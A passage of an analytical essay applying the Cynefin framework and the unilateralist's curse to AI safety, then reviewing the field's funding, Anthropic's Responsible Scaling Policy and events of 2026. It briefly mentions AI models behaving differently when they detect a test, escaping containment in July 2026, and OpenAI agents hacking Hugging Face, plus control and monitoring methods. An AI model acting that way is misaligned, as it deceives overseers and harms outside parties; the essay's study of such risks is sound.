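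Snowden and Rancati also propose a "wrecking crew" of mavericks who look for unintended consequences. At the nonprofit, the crew might point out that the paid engineers could choose very easy projects to make sure they finish.

### The European Commission's guide

The guide came out in February 2021, during the Covid pandemic. Snowden and Rancati advise leaders in a new crisis to set strict limits at once, to gain time to find out what is happening. Leaders should then loosen the limits and let small teams make decisions while the centre coordinates them. Their examples include confining people to their homes, which governments could not keep up for long, and social distancing, which let people continue essential activities.

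They also recommend asking people with different backgrounds for their views separately. In a study they describe, 24 radiologists looked for lung nodules in a series of scans, and the last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Most missed the gorilla, and the few who saw it changed their minds after talking to the others.

The guide is an official publication, but it carries a disclaimer that it is not Commission policy, and Snowden, one of its two authors, invented the framework. Stephen Quest, who ran the Joint Research Centre, admits in the foreword that he struggled for years to apply Snowden's ideas in public administration. He found it helpful to ask whether a problem was simple, complicated or complex, but called this "a very superficial use" of the framework. As head of the Commission's IT department, he ran a pilot that mapped customers' stories.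 The pilot helped shape the department's strategy, but the method did not spread much further.

### Critics and Snowden's answers

The most serious criticism is that hardly anyone has tested whether Cynefin improves decisions. Lund University's *The Cynefin Framework*, a course page, reports the criticism that the framework has mostly anecdotal support and a weak theoretical foundation. Product on Purpose's *Cynefin* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of decision methods, reports finding no controlled study of the framework and rejects it for the catalogue. The entry quotes *Diagnostic Reasoning in Internal Medicine* (2021), which sorts patients into Cynefin's domains, from a cut finger (simple) to a frail 78-year-old with a fever and several other illnesses (complex). That paper concedes of the framework that "scientific proof of its validity has yet to be provided".

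Kurtz and Snowden had already answered this by writing that the framework's value lies less in logical argument or empirical verification than in how it affects the people who use it. But researchers could measure that effect too, by giving the same problems to teams with and without training in the framework and comparing their decisions.

Other critics object to the boundaries because real problems often seem to fall between two domains. Snowden replies on the website of his firm, The Cynefin Company, that people given a spectrum from chaotic to stable would settle wherever they felt most comfortable. A boundary, he argues, makes them choose a side and may get them to accept an approach they dislike. This is a sensible reason to use boundaries in a discussion, but it doesn't show that the boundaries are in the right places.

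The choice of domain also depends on who is choosing. *Amidst Uncertainty -- or Not?* (2021), a case study of decisions at software start-ups, disputes an earlier view that start-ups operate somewhere between the complex and chaotic domains. Kurtz and Snowden accept that observers disagree, and have groups sort concrete examples together. They regard a smaller area of disagreement as progress towards a decision, but a group can still agree on the wrong domain.

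Tom Graves called the framework "enormously powerful and enlightening" in Tetradian's *More on chaos and Cynefin* (2010), but complained that the chaotic domain got very little attention. In 2024 Snowden acknowledged that he may have been too confident that his use of the word "chaos" was clear. According to Product on Purpose, Graves has also questioned whether Cynefin is pseudoscience or even a cult of personality.

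### Three AI safety tasks

When an employee leaves an AI company, somebody has to cancel their access to the model weights. This is a clear task, and a checklist is the best way to do it. The main danger is complacency, since the checklist won't include an account that nobody remembers creating.

Testing whether a chatbot's safeguards stop it from helping someone build a weapon may be partly complicated and partly complex. Experts can try the known attacks, find the weak points and repair them, so measuring the safeguards against those attacks is complicated. Finding out how attackers will react is complex, because they respond to each repair and learn from one another.

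A third task is setting rules for how AI agents from many companies trade and negotiate with one another. The task seems complex because the results will depend on how the agents interact, so regulators could start with several small, separate markets. An economist might reply that existing theory predicts most of what would happen. A security official might worry that the agents would act too fast for anyone to follow, and want a shutdown mechanism in place before the trials begin.

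Kurtz and Snowden noticed that people pull an important issue towards the domain where they feel most powerful. People who like stable order write rules, experts ask for more research, politicians widen their contacts and would-be dictators seek absolute control. In AI safety, someone who thinks controlling superhuman AI is a technical problem with a discoverable answer will call it complicated and want a research plan, while someone who expects surprises at every stage will call it complex and want experiments. They can use Cynefin to see where they differ, though not to decide who is right.

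### Published applications to AI

Few people have published applications of Cynefin to AI, and the clearest one is about software. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that a programmer can move a task from complex to complicated by first writing automated tests that define exactly what the program must do.

In one of Zietsman's experiments, four AI reviewers each checked five short programs five times. Each program had one planted error that counted as an error only under an outside convention, such as how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. Without being told the conventions, the reviewers caught the error in 57 of the 100 reviews, and all four missed the error involving medical codes every time. The automatic tests caught all five errors, though Zietsman points out that the tests had an unfair advantage because whoever wrote them knew where the errors were.

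The experiment gives a reasonable argument for writing such tests, but it doesn't show a task changing domains. Kurtz and Snowden call something known or knowable if society or the organization knows it, even if a particular person doesn't. The fuel rule was already in print, so the task was never complex in their sense.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) applies similar ideas about complexity to AI law. It treats each regulation as an intervention whose effects officials must keep observing and reassessing. The aim is to steer away from harmful patterns rather than eliminate risk. Like Lindblom's small steps, this approach works only if harms show up early enough for officials to correct them.

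### When failure may be permanent

A very capable AI system could be both complex in Snowden's sense and able to do permanent harm. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes complex systems as prone to rare but large cascades, in which small changes can have very different overall effects. This unpredictability makes plans unreliable, and it can also make small experiments dangerous.

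The field guide gives the example of cane toads. In 1935 people brought about 100 of them to Australia to eat the beetles that were damaging sugarcane, bred them in captivity and released some 2,400 of their young. The toads failed to control the beetles and did enormous harm to native wildlife. The project began small, but nobody could reverse it once the toads were breeding in the wild. Publishing a model's weights has the same problem, because the developer can't recall the copies other people have made.

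A long run of successful trials is also less reassuring than it seems. If each trial had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 trials without one.

Snowden and Boone's example of an experiment with lives at stake is a scene from the film *Apollo 13*. Engineers on the ground have to find a solution using only the materials the astronauts have on board, or the crew will die. The engineers test their ideas on duplicates of those materials, so a failed attempt doesn't endanger the mission.

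AI researchers can likewise test a model in a closed environment, or test a weaker model first. Duplicate bits of plastic behave like the originals, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and a weaker model may lack the ability that makes the stronger one dangerous. The environment may also fail to contain the model, as the escapes of July 2026 showed.

So Snowden's advice still applies to the parts of the problem where people can undo a failure. Researchers can try several safeguards on contained models, ask critics for independent opinions, and decide beforehand who may stop a trial. They can also follow his advice for chaotic situations and set strict limits before they know exactly what they are dealing with. None of this justifies an irreversible step, such as giving a system control that people could not take back. They should not take such a step without an analysis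 strong enough to show that it is safe.

Kurtz and Snowden also mention that people can sometimes move a system from complexity to order and keep it there. A company could restrict an AI agent to a few tools and a closed network until experts can predict what it will do. But the agent would be less useful, and the company might lose customers to a competitor that didn't restrict its own agent.

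## What uncoordinated action costs

A company that keeps its AI agent on a closed network does little to make the world safer if a competitor releases a similar agent the next day. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the actor with the highest opinion of that step decides for everybody, and this can go wrong even if all of them mean well. People who work separately may also duplicate or undo one another's work, or leave gaps that each thinks somebody else has filled.

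### The most optimistic actor decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian rancher, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, partly to hunt. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of the *unilateralist's curse*, the tendency for well-meaning actors to take a harmful step too often when any one of them can take it alone.

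In their model, N actors consider the same act, and none of them knows its true value for the common good, V, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each actor's estimate equals V plus a random error, and each acts if their own estimate is positive. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

An actor holds back from a harmful act unless their error is larger than −V. The chance of holding back is therefore Φ(−V/σ), where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The act happens unless all N actors hold back:

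P(someone acts) = 1 − [Φ(−V/σ)]<sup>N</sup>

Suppose several research teams, none of them selfish or biased, separately discover a way around the safeguards on a widely used AI model. Publishing it would help attackers more than it would help the people who repair safeguards, so V is −1. If σ is 1, a typical misjudgment is about as large as the harm, and each team correctly stays silent with probability Φ(1), or 0.841. A single team would publish 16 percent of the time. With five teams, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.841<sup>5</sup>, or 42 percent, so somebody publishes 58 percent of the time. With ten teams, somebody publishes 82 percent of the time.

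If the five teams voted and published only with a majority, they would publish 3 percent of the time. That figure is right only if their mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if they read the same forums and learned from the same people. In the middle column of the table, half the variance in each team's error comes from a mistake they all share.

| Who decides to publish | Independent errors | Half-shared errors | Identical errors |
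|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five teams | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| Any one of ten teams | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| A majority of five teams | 3% | 11% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the curse because they make it less likely that one team will be much more optimistic than the rest. But they also make voting less useful. If five teams make identical errors, their vote is no more accurate than one team's judgment.

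Requiring everyone's consent is not always the cautious choice, because it lets any one actor block a good act, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can. By the same calculation, if five AI companies all had to agree on a safety standard with a value of +1, at least one would wrongly reject it 58 percent of the time.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. People in this situation should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. The table compares several ways to do this for five actors with independent errors, where a harmful act is worth −1 and a good act is worth +1.

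| Rule | Harmful act happens | Good act doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone may act, but only if their estimate is above 1 | 11% | 3% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 16% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| Everyone pools their estimates | 1% | 1% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.01% | 58% |

In the table, sharing information and reasons works best, but it is often the hardest to do. The teams may not know about one another, and explaining the attack to other teams could cause the spread they are worried about. The teams may also still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

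Somebody has to decide who can vote. If only the teams that could publish may vote, the people an attack would hurt have no say. This rule also excludes researchers who thought the line of work too dangerous to start, so the vote favours optimists. A team that intends to publish regardless of the vote's outcome has a weak claim to take part.

A group can also defer to one person or institution. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting, though that person could still make mistakes. More realistically, people can follow existing laws and customs or set up a new procedure. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where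 they broadly agreed on guidelines. AI companies would find such a pause harder, because they would lose sales to anyone who didn't join.

Somebody who can't consult the others can require a higher estimate of an act's value before going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if good and bad acts are equally common, the best minimum estimate is 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. A higher minimum makes sense because her decision matters only if everyone else has held back, and in that case they have probably noticed something she missed.

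*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay for people who campaign on behalf of AI systems that might have feelings, recommends red teaming, or asking critics to find the flaws in a plan before anyone carries it out. In its example, ten organizations each have a 10 percent chance of misjudging a difficult case, so the chance that none of them makes the mistake is 35 percent. If red teaming reduced each organization's error rate to 3 percent, that chance would rise to 74 percent. The error rates are invented, but the example shows that small improvements in judgment make a big difference when many people can act.

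The essay also suggests bargaining. For example, one organization might want to start a protest movement while another wants to lobby Congress, and each might expect the other's campaign to ruin its own. They could agree on a slower approach that is neither's first choice.

### Would sensible people make this mistake?

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, points out that the curse depends on people acting on their first impressions. In its example, 15 people could each write a risky paper, and each person's impression of whether it would do good is right 75 percent of the time. If they all trust their impressions and the paper would do harm, there is a 99 percent chance that someone writes it. But this behavior isn't stable, because one person's choice matters only if the other 14 have decided against writing, which is evidence that the paper would do harm. If everyone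 therefore decides not to write, though, their decisions are no longer evidence about the paper, and each person has a reason to write after all.

In the solution the post describes, a person with a favourable impression writes the paper only about 15 percent of the time. A harmful paper would then still appear about 43 percent of the time, and a useful one would go unwritten about 18 percent of the time. Careful reasoning therefore helps, but talking to the others helps much more, since a majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

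People don't seem to reason this carefully. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Participants often acted when their evidence was only slightly favourable, even though other people might have known more. They also disliked being the only one to blame for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from doing something useful. The tendency to act on slight evidence was usually stronger, but fear of blame reduced it when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

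In one of the experiments, a group had to choose between two boxes, one of which held a reward. Each member had a private clue of known reliability, and the group opened box A unless at least one member insisted on box B. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a simulation of this game, fits simple formulas to the results. With a small reward, the formulas imply that members of a group of three insisted on box B if their clue was at least 76 percent reliable, close to the best threshold of 75 percent. In a group of 40, the best threshold is about 96 percent, but people's threshold rises only to 77 percent. People seem to have barely adjusted for the number of others who could act.

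If AI safety researchers behave in the same way, the risk of a harmful publication or release will grow as the field does.

### When the dissenter is right

Conformity can silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that revealed how badly the war in Vietnam was going. Most of the others who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this case and admit that universal conformity might have made history worse. But they argue that we may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a vote with a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also argue that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, and that such deference is weaker in science today.

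*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, says this concedes the argument. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who told his fellow doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. People already face strong pressure to conform, from lost promotions to prison, and the post argues that a general principle of conformity would add to it. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should have to name the specific harm the project would do.

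Letting people act on their own judgment seems right for most of life, but less so for acts that nobody can undo. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials can catch mistakes. Society also benefits from people starting businesses, even though most fail. The unilateralist's curse matters more for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where no later check exists. Armstrong puts future AI in all three categories.

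A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests a good compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Researchers should form their own views and argue for them publicly, because otherwise they will make the same errors and voting won't correct them. They should be more cautious about acting on those views when others would bear the harm.

### A public resignation from Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Five days later, the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that his announcement had 169 million views. Other employees could have made a similar announcement, so he was in the position that Bostrom and colleagues describe.

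Coxon's warning reached an enormous audience, and colleagues who had reason to deny it largely supported it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo.

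The case against the announcement is that it may have helped the field's opponents. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a sudden wave of attacks on former employees and organizations that warn about AI. The critics accused them of running a paid influence campaign, argued for leaving AI unregulated, and gained support from several politicians and within the White House. Meanwhile, Amodei published a plan to continue building AI.

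Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted much of the backlash. If so, they might have found another occasion for it, and blaming Coxon for all of it would be unfair. Johnston also concedes that well-funded groups do spread warnings about AI, so the critics' suspicions had some basis.

Hubinger and Amodei agreed with much of what Coxon said, but they may not have thought it wise to say it that way. Others may have stayed quiet because they expected a backlash, which would have been a reason for Coxon to hesitate. Or they may have had salaries, shares and friends to lose, in which case their silence would be poor evidence that speaking out was harmful. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and nobody can know how the autumn would have gone if Coxon had left quietly, so I would not count the resignation as a clear example of the curse.

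The public campaign against Anthropic two months later had many more supporters. But its petition, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, also lists only the people who agreed to sign it, so readers can't tell how many others thought it was a bad idea.

### Duplicated work, false coverage and cross-purposes

Working separately can cause problems even when no one person makes a rash decision. Suppose ten teams each choose one of ten equally important research questions at random. Each question has a 35 percent chance of not being chosen, so on average three or four questions go unstudied while several teams work on the same ones.

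In AI safety, for instance, three nonprofits might each spend six months building almost the same test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. They might have good reason to keep their tests secret, since a company could otherwise train its model to pass them. Some repetition is useful because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes. But if the nonprofits don't know about one another, they can't compare results, so they repeat the work without that benefit.

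A gap in safety testing is more dangerous if everyone thinks somebody has covered it. A company might assume that a government institute has tested its new model for dangerous abilities, when the institute has only tested an earlier version without the tools that customers will use. A nonprofit that could have run the missing tests might see two large organizations involved and work on something else. Without anyone lying, the company would end up selling a model that nobody has tested.

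Adding reviewers can let more faults through if each relies on the others. One careful reviewer might catch 80 percent of serious faults. Three reviewers who each expect the others to be careful might catch only 30 percent each, or 66 percent together.

People who are sincerely working on AI safety can also undo one another's work because they define the problem differently. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Someone who thinks the main problem is the lack of a national standard could reasonably support such a bill, while someone more worried about companies escaping strict rules would see it destroy years of work in the states.

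The campaign against Anthropic may have the same problem later. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) reports that the campaign's signers include both AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. They can agree to criticize Anthropic without agreeing on anything else. If the campaign weakens the company, some will want its competitors to slow down too, and others will want them to speed up.

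### What information can fix

Duplicated work is the easiest of these problems to reduce. A public register of current projects, including abandoned ones, would let teams avoid repeating work by accident, and researchers who keep their tests secret could at least list the topics. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers subjects from evaluating AI systems to assessing the risk of losing control of them. Such a list can draw attention to neglected questions, but researchers might all choose the same one unless they can also see who is working on what.

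Testers can also expose false coverage by publishing which version they tested, which tools they used, and what they left out. Someone must still run the missing tests. A funder can pay for them if the developer cooperates, but only a government can require a developer to give testers access.

Conflicting aims are harder to resolve than disagreements about facts, which new evidence may settle. If two groups disagree about whether misuse or concentrated power is the greater danger, sharing information may only make the conflict clearer. They can bargain over the parts that matter less to each of them, but where they want incompatible laws, a legislature has to choose.

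Well-meaning researchers can often avoid the unilateralist's curse by consulting one another, if they are willing to accept an answer they dislike. Consultation won't stop someone who has made up their mind, or a company that profits from going ahead. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that people often need a *commitment device*, such as a penalty for breaking a promise, to make the promise binding, and that some devices need the consent of several parties. For an irreversible act such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, the penalty or prohibition has to exist beforehand.

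A national law may not be enough either. Bostrom and colleagues note that if each country makes its own rules, the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries, because the country with the most favorable view of an act is the most likely to allow it. Governments would then need an enforceable agreement, unless each came to see restraint as in its own interest.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models that second possibility. A state's decision depends on whether it expects to lose more from a superintelligence escaping human control than it expects to gain from racing to build one. In a simplified example with invented payoffs, a state expects to gain 30 from racing and sees a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. It should stop if it would lose more than 200 in a catastrophe, since 15 percent of 200 is 30. If better evidence convinced it that the chance was 30 percent, that threshold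 would fall to 100. Researchers could therefore change a state's decision just by measuring the risk better. But a state that still expected a net gain from racing would have no reason to stop unless others could make racing less worthwhile.

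## What the AI safety field has actually done

Mintzberg tracked an organization's strategy by looking first at its actions and then at its intentions. This method also works on the AI safety field, though less neatly, because a field has no minutes or annual reports. People in the field have started organizations, made grants, chosen research topics, written company policies and helped draft laws. Some of them also wrote down beforehand what they hoped for, so we can compare their intentions with the results.

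### People and money

The table divides the field's history by when people founded its technical and policy teams.

| Period | Teams founded | Per year | What people in the field mostly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2015 | 11 | Fewer than 1 | Wrote about superintelligence at a few small institutes |
| 2016–2020 | 24 | About 5 | Opened university research groups and policy centres |
| 2021–2022 | 30 | 15 | Started Anthropic and several nonprofits that experiment on language models |
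| 2023–2025 | 50 | About 18 | Wrote company safety frameworks, opened government testing institutes and worked on the first laws |

The counts come from lists of 115 teams as of September 2025. An organization with both a technical and a policy team appears twice, and groups that shut down early are mostly missing, so the early figures are probably too low. Even so, the founding rate roughly tripled in 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so public excitement about chatbots can't have started the boom, though it may have kept it going.

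About 400 people worked full time at AI safety organizations in 2022. By September 2025 there were about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and related work. Both figures are rough, since they leave out university researchers who do safety work under another name and include some policy staff who spend much of their time on other subjects. Between 2,000 and 2,500 newcomers were due to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone.

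Money has grown even faster. These are the figures in the November 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin*:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 5% |
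| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 3% |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | 7% |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its share has fallen from 72 percent to 54 percent even though its giving has more than doubled. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) counts a slightly different set of grants and puts the total at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

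The money is a little more concentrated than the table shows, because Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. The OpenAI Foundation's entry is an estimate, because the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November 1. The table leaves out what companies and governments spend on their own safety staff.

### Companies that people founded out of worry

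Some of the companies now competing to build advanced AI exist partly because people were afraid of it. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, recounts how Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's main donor. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, the first AI company whose stated mission was to build an AI as general as a human mind.

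OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant while it was still a nonprofit. In 2021, people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, with safety as its main selling point to researchers. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the offering the largest ever.

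Each company was founded deliberately, and each added a competitor. Nobody seems to have planned a race between three companies whose founders all talked about safety, so this pattern, which many people in the field regret, is emergent for the field as a whole.

### The growth of testing

METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, three of the main organizations that test AI models, all date from 2023. In 2025 they had about 100 staff in total, roughly a sixth of everyone on the technical list.

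Grant funding also shifted towards testing. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, published in October 2024, sorted Open Philanthropy's published grants by subject. Of the $28 million Open Philanthropy had given to technical safety that year, 68 percent was for evaluations and benchmarks, mostly through one call for proposals. Its grants for all other technical safety work had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024. The analysis probably exaggerates the fall, because it classified most grants by name alone and the public database is incomplete. But the shift towards testing is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal.

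Many people who promoted testing hoped that a worrying result would make a company stop or a government step in. Companies now test their models routinely, and outsiders grade them on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment because the company runs a broader set of tests and works with various external testers.

The results have been much less decisive than people hoped. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported was also ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. The 2024 grant analysis raised the concern that the field would learn exactly when dangerous systems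 arrive without stopping anyone from building them, and so far that concern looks justified.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023–2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a similar framework. The policy consisted of if-then commitments that matched safeguards to each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if its models were about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready.

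On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy and published an assessment of what it had originally hoped for.

| Hope in 2023 | Result by February 2026 |
|---|---|
| The policy would push Anthropic to build safeguards | It built filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and applied its stricter protections from May 2025 |
| Other companies would follow | OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months |
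| Reaching a danger level would convince others of the risk | The tests were too ambiguous to convince many people |
| Governments would help with the hardest safeguards | California, New York and the EU began to require published frameworks, but safety made little progress at the federal level in the United States |

This is the company's assessment of itself, but outsiders confirm much of the second row. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks.

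The third version no longer contains the promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the whole idea. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted companies to feel embarrassed if they missed their own targets, regulators to have tested practices to copy, and everyone to agree more about the risks.

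He reports partial success on the first of these. Making a model hard to trick into giving dangerous answers takes cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment got them to cooperate. He is unsure whether this particular goal deserved so much effort.

But people understood the next levels to require protection against hackers working for states, and the research organization RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach those levels within two years. The old policy could then have required a pause lasting years, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models hadn't reached those levels. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but a safety rule is poorly designed if people are penalized for reporting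 danger.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it can change, and a report every three to six months on the risks from its models. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it might lower if competitors did without them, whereas it now starts with weaker commitments and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. They disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also note that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work.

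Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0.

The safeguards and the imitation by other companies were deliberate, at least for Anthropic. The pause went unrealized, and it is harder to say whether anyone had intended it. METR's original proposal let a company continue in some circumstances if its rivals wouldn't stop, which supports Karnofsky's account. But Anthropic described its old policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. People who took this literally read it correctly, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave.

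### The plan of 2024

In April 2026, a researcher who had helped write the original proposal for such policies looked back on two years of work in a LessWrong series, *Have we already lost?* (2026). The series described "the plan" as of mid-2024. People would first buy time, mainly through conditional commitments by companies and agreed red lines. They would then get useful research out of AI systems that were powerful but not too powerful, controlling them with makeshift methods. Finally, they would turn that research into technical and policy solutions.

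The plan was based on the assumptions that nobody could halt AI development soon and that people couldn't solve the technical problems in time without help from AI. Those who followed it put a lot of effort into Anthropic, which they saw as a good place to do research, a pioneer of voluntary commitments and a way to influence decisions about AI. They also worked on evaluating models, controlling current ones and understanding what happens inside them. The author thinks the community largely did what it set out to do.

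Attempts to buy time mostly failed. Voluntary commitments seemed unlikely to stop a company, other companies' policies were looser than Anthropic's, and Anthropic had loosened its own. AI also progressed so quickly that it seemed possible that programming would be almost fully automated by 2028. The American government had turned against much of the safety agenda.

The author was happier with the second part. Makeshift alignment and control methods had kept working on more capable models than some people expected. Models were still bad at acting covertly, and their written reasoning remained useful for monitoring them. More ambitious research programmes had not produced major results. This verdict looks a little generous now, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

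People had put the least work into the third part, and many had hoped to improvise. The author still answered no to the question in the title. Most government testing institutes and company safety teams had survived, the public was suspicious of AI, and Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI.

That last success had a downside. The author thought Anthropic now used more than half of the field's safety talent, weighted by skill, and that the field hardly existed independently of it. A commenter called this an exaggeration. The 2025 lists support the commenter, since they place only 40 of about 600 technical staff at Anthropic, but they probably undercount company employees and don't account for skill.

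Another commenter objected that this had been "the Constellation Plan", named after a research centre in Berkeley, and never the plan of the whole field. Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, had worked to make sure people could pursue other plans. MIRI, for example, had already turned mainly to policy. The 2024 plan is therefore good evidence of what one influential group intended, but much weaker evidence of what the rest of the field intended.

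### Deliberate, umbrella, imposed or emergent?

The field's strategy was deliberate only if most of its members shared a plan before they acted. The best evidence that they did comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before he became a grantmaker. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he credits government testing institutes, company scaling policies and a draft of the EU's code for AI developers to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. He has an interest in saying so, because his employer has paid for a lot of such work. He is probably right that these things didn't happen by accident, but dozens of people working on separate projects don't amount to a shared plan.

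Coefficient has enough money to set the boundaries of an umbrella strategy. Until recently it mostly picked people and proposals. By spring 2026 its staff were also identifying gaps, finding people to fill them and helping those people start organizations, as the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains. Staff had dozens of such projects in mind, including more outside auditors and a scorecard for AI companies. In September Coefficient invited would-be founders to apply for anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

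One organization it helped start, Redwood Research, has already proved useful. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI turned to Redwood after the attack on Hugging Face.

But most of the field's teams are older than this approach. For a while after late 2022, only one person at Open Philanthropy focused on technical research grants. Peter Favaloro, who later made such grants, said that a staff shortage had limited the grants, and that he and his colleagues were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Some of what looks like a funder's preference may therefore be the result of a backlog.

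Funders don't always get the pattern they expect, either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that one part of its 2026 round, the Freedom Track, would distribute $2 million to $4 million, but the track ended up with $31 million, the most of the three. Coefficient's own network is divided over Anthropic, so any umbrella that covers it must be broad. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, whose chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, signed November's statement against Anthropic. Karnofsky, who rewrote Anthropic's policy, had earlier co-founded GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient partly grew.

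Competition explains the companies' behavior better. Anthropic gives it as the main reason for dropping the pause, and Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon said when he resigned that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating their competitors than on safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and all gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. The four companies have different founders and histories but made the same change within two years, so they were probably responding to the same pressure, though it may have come from governments as much as from rivals.

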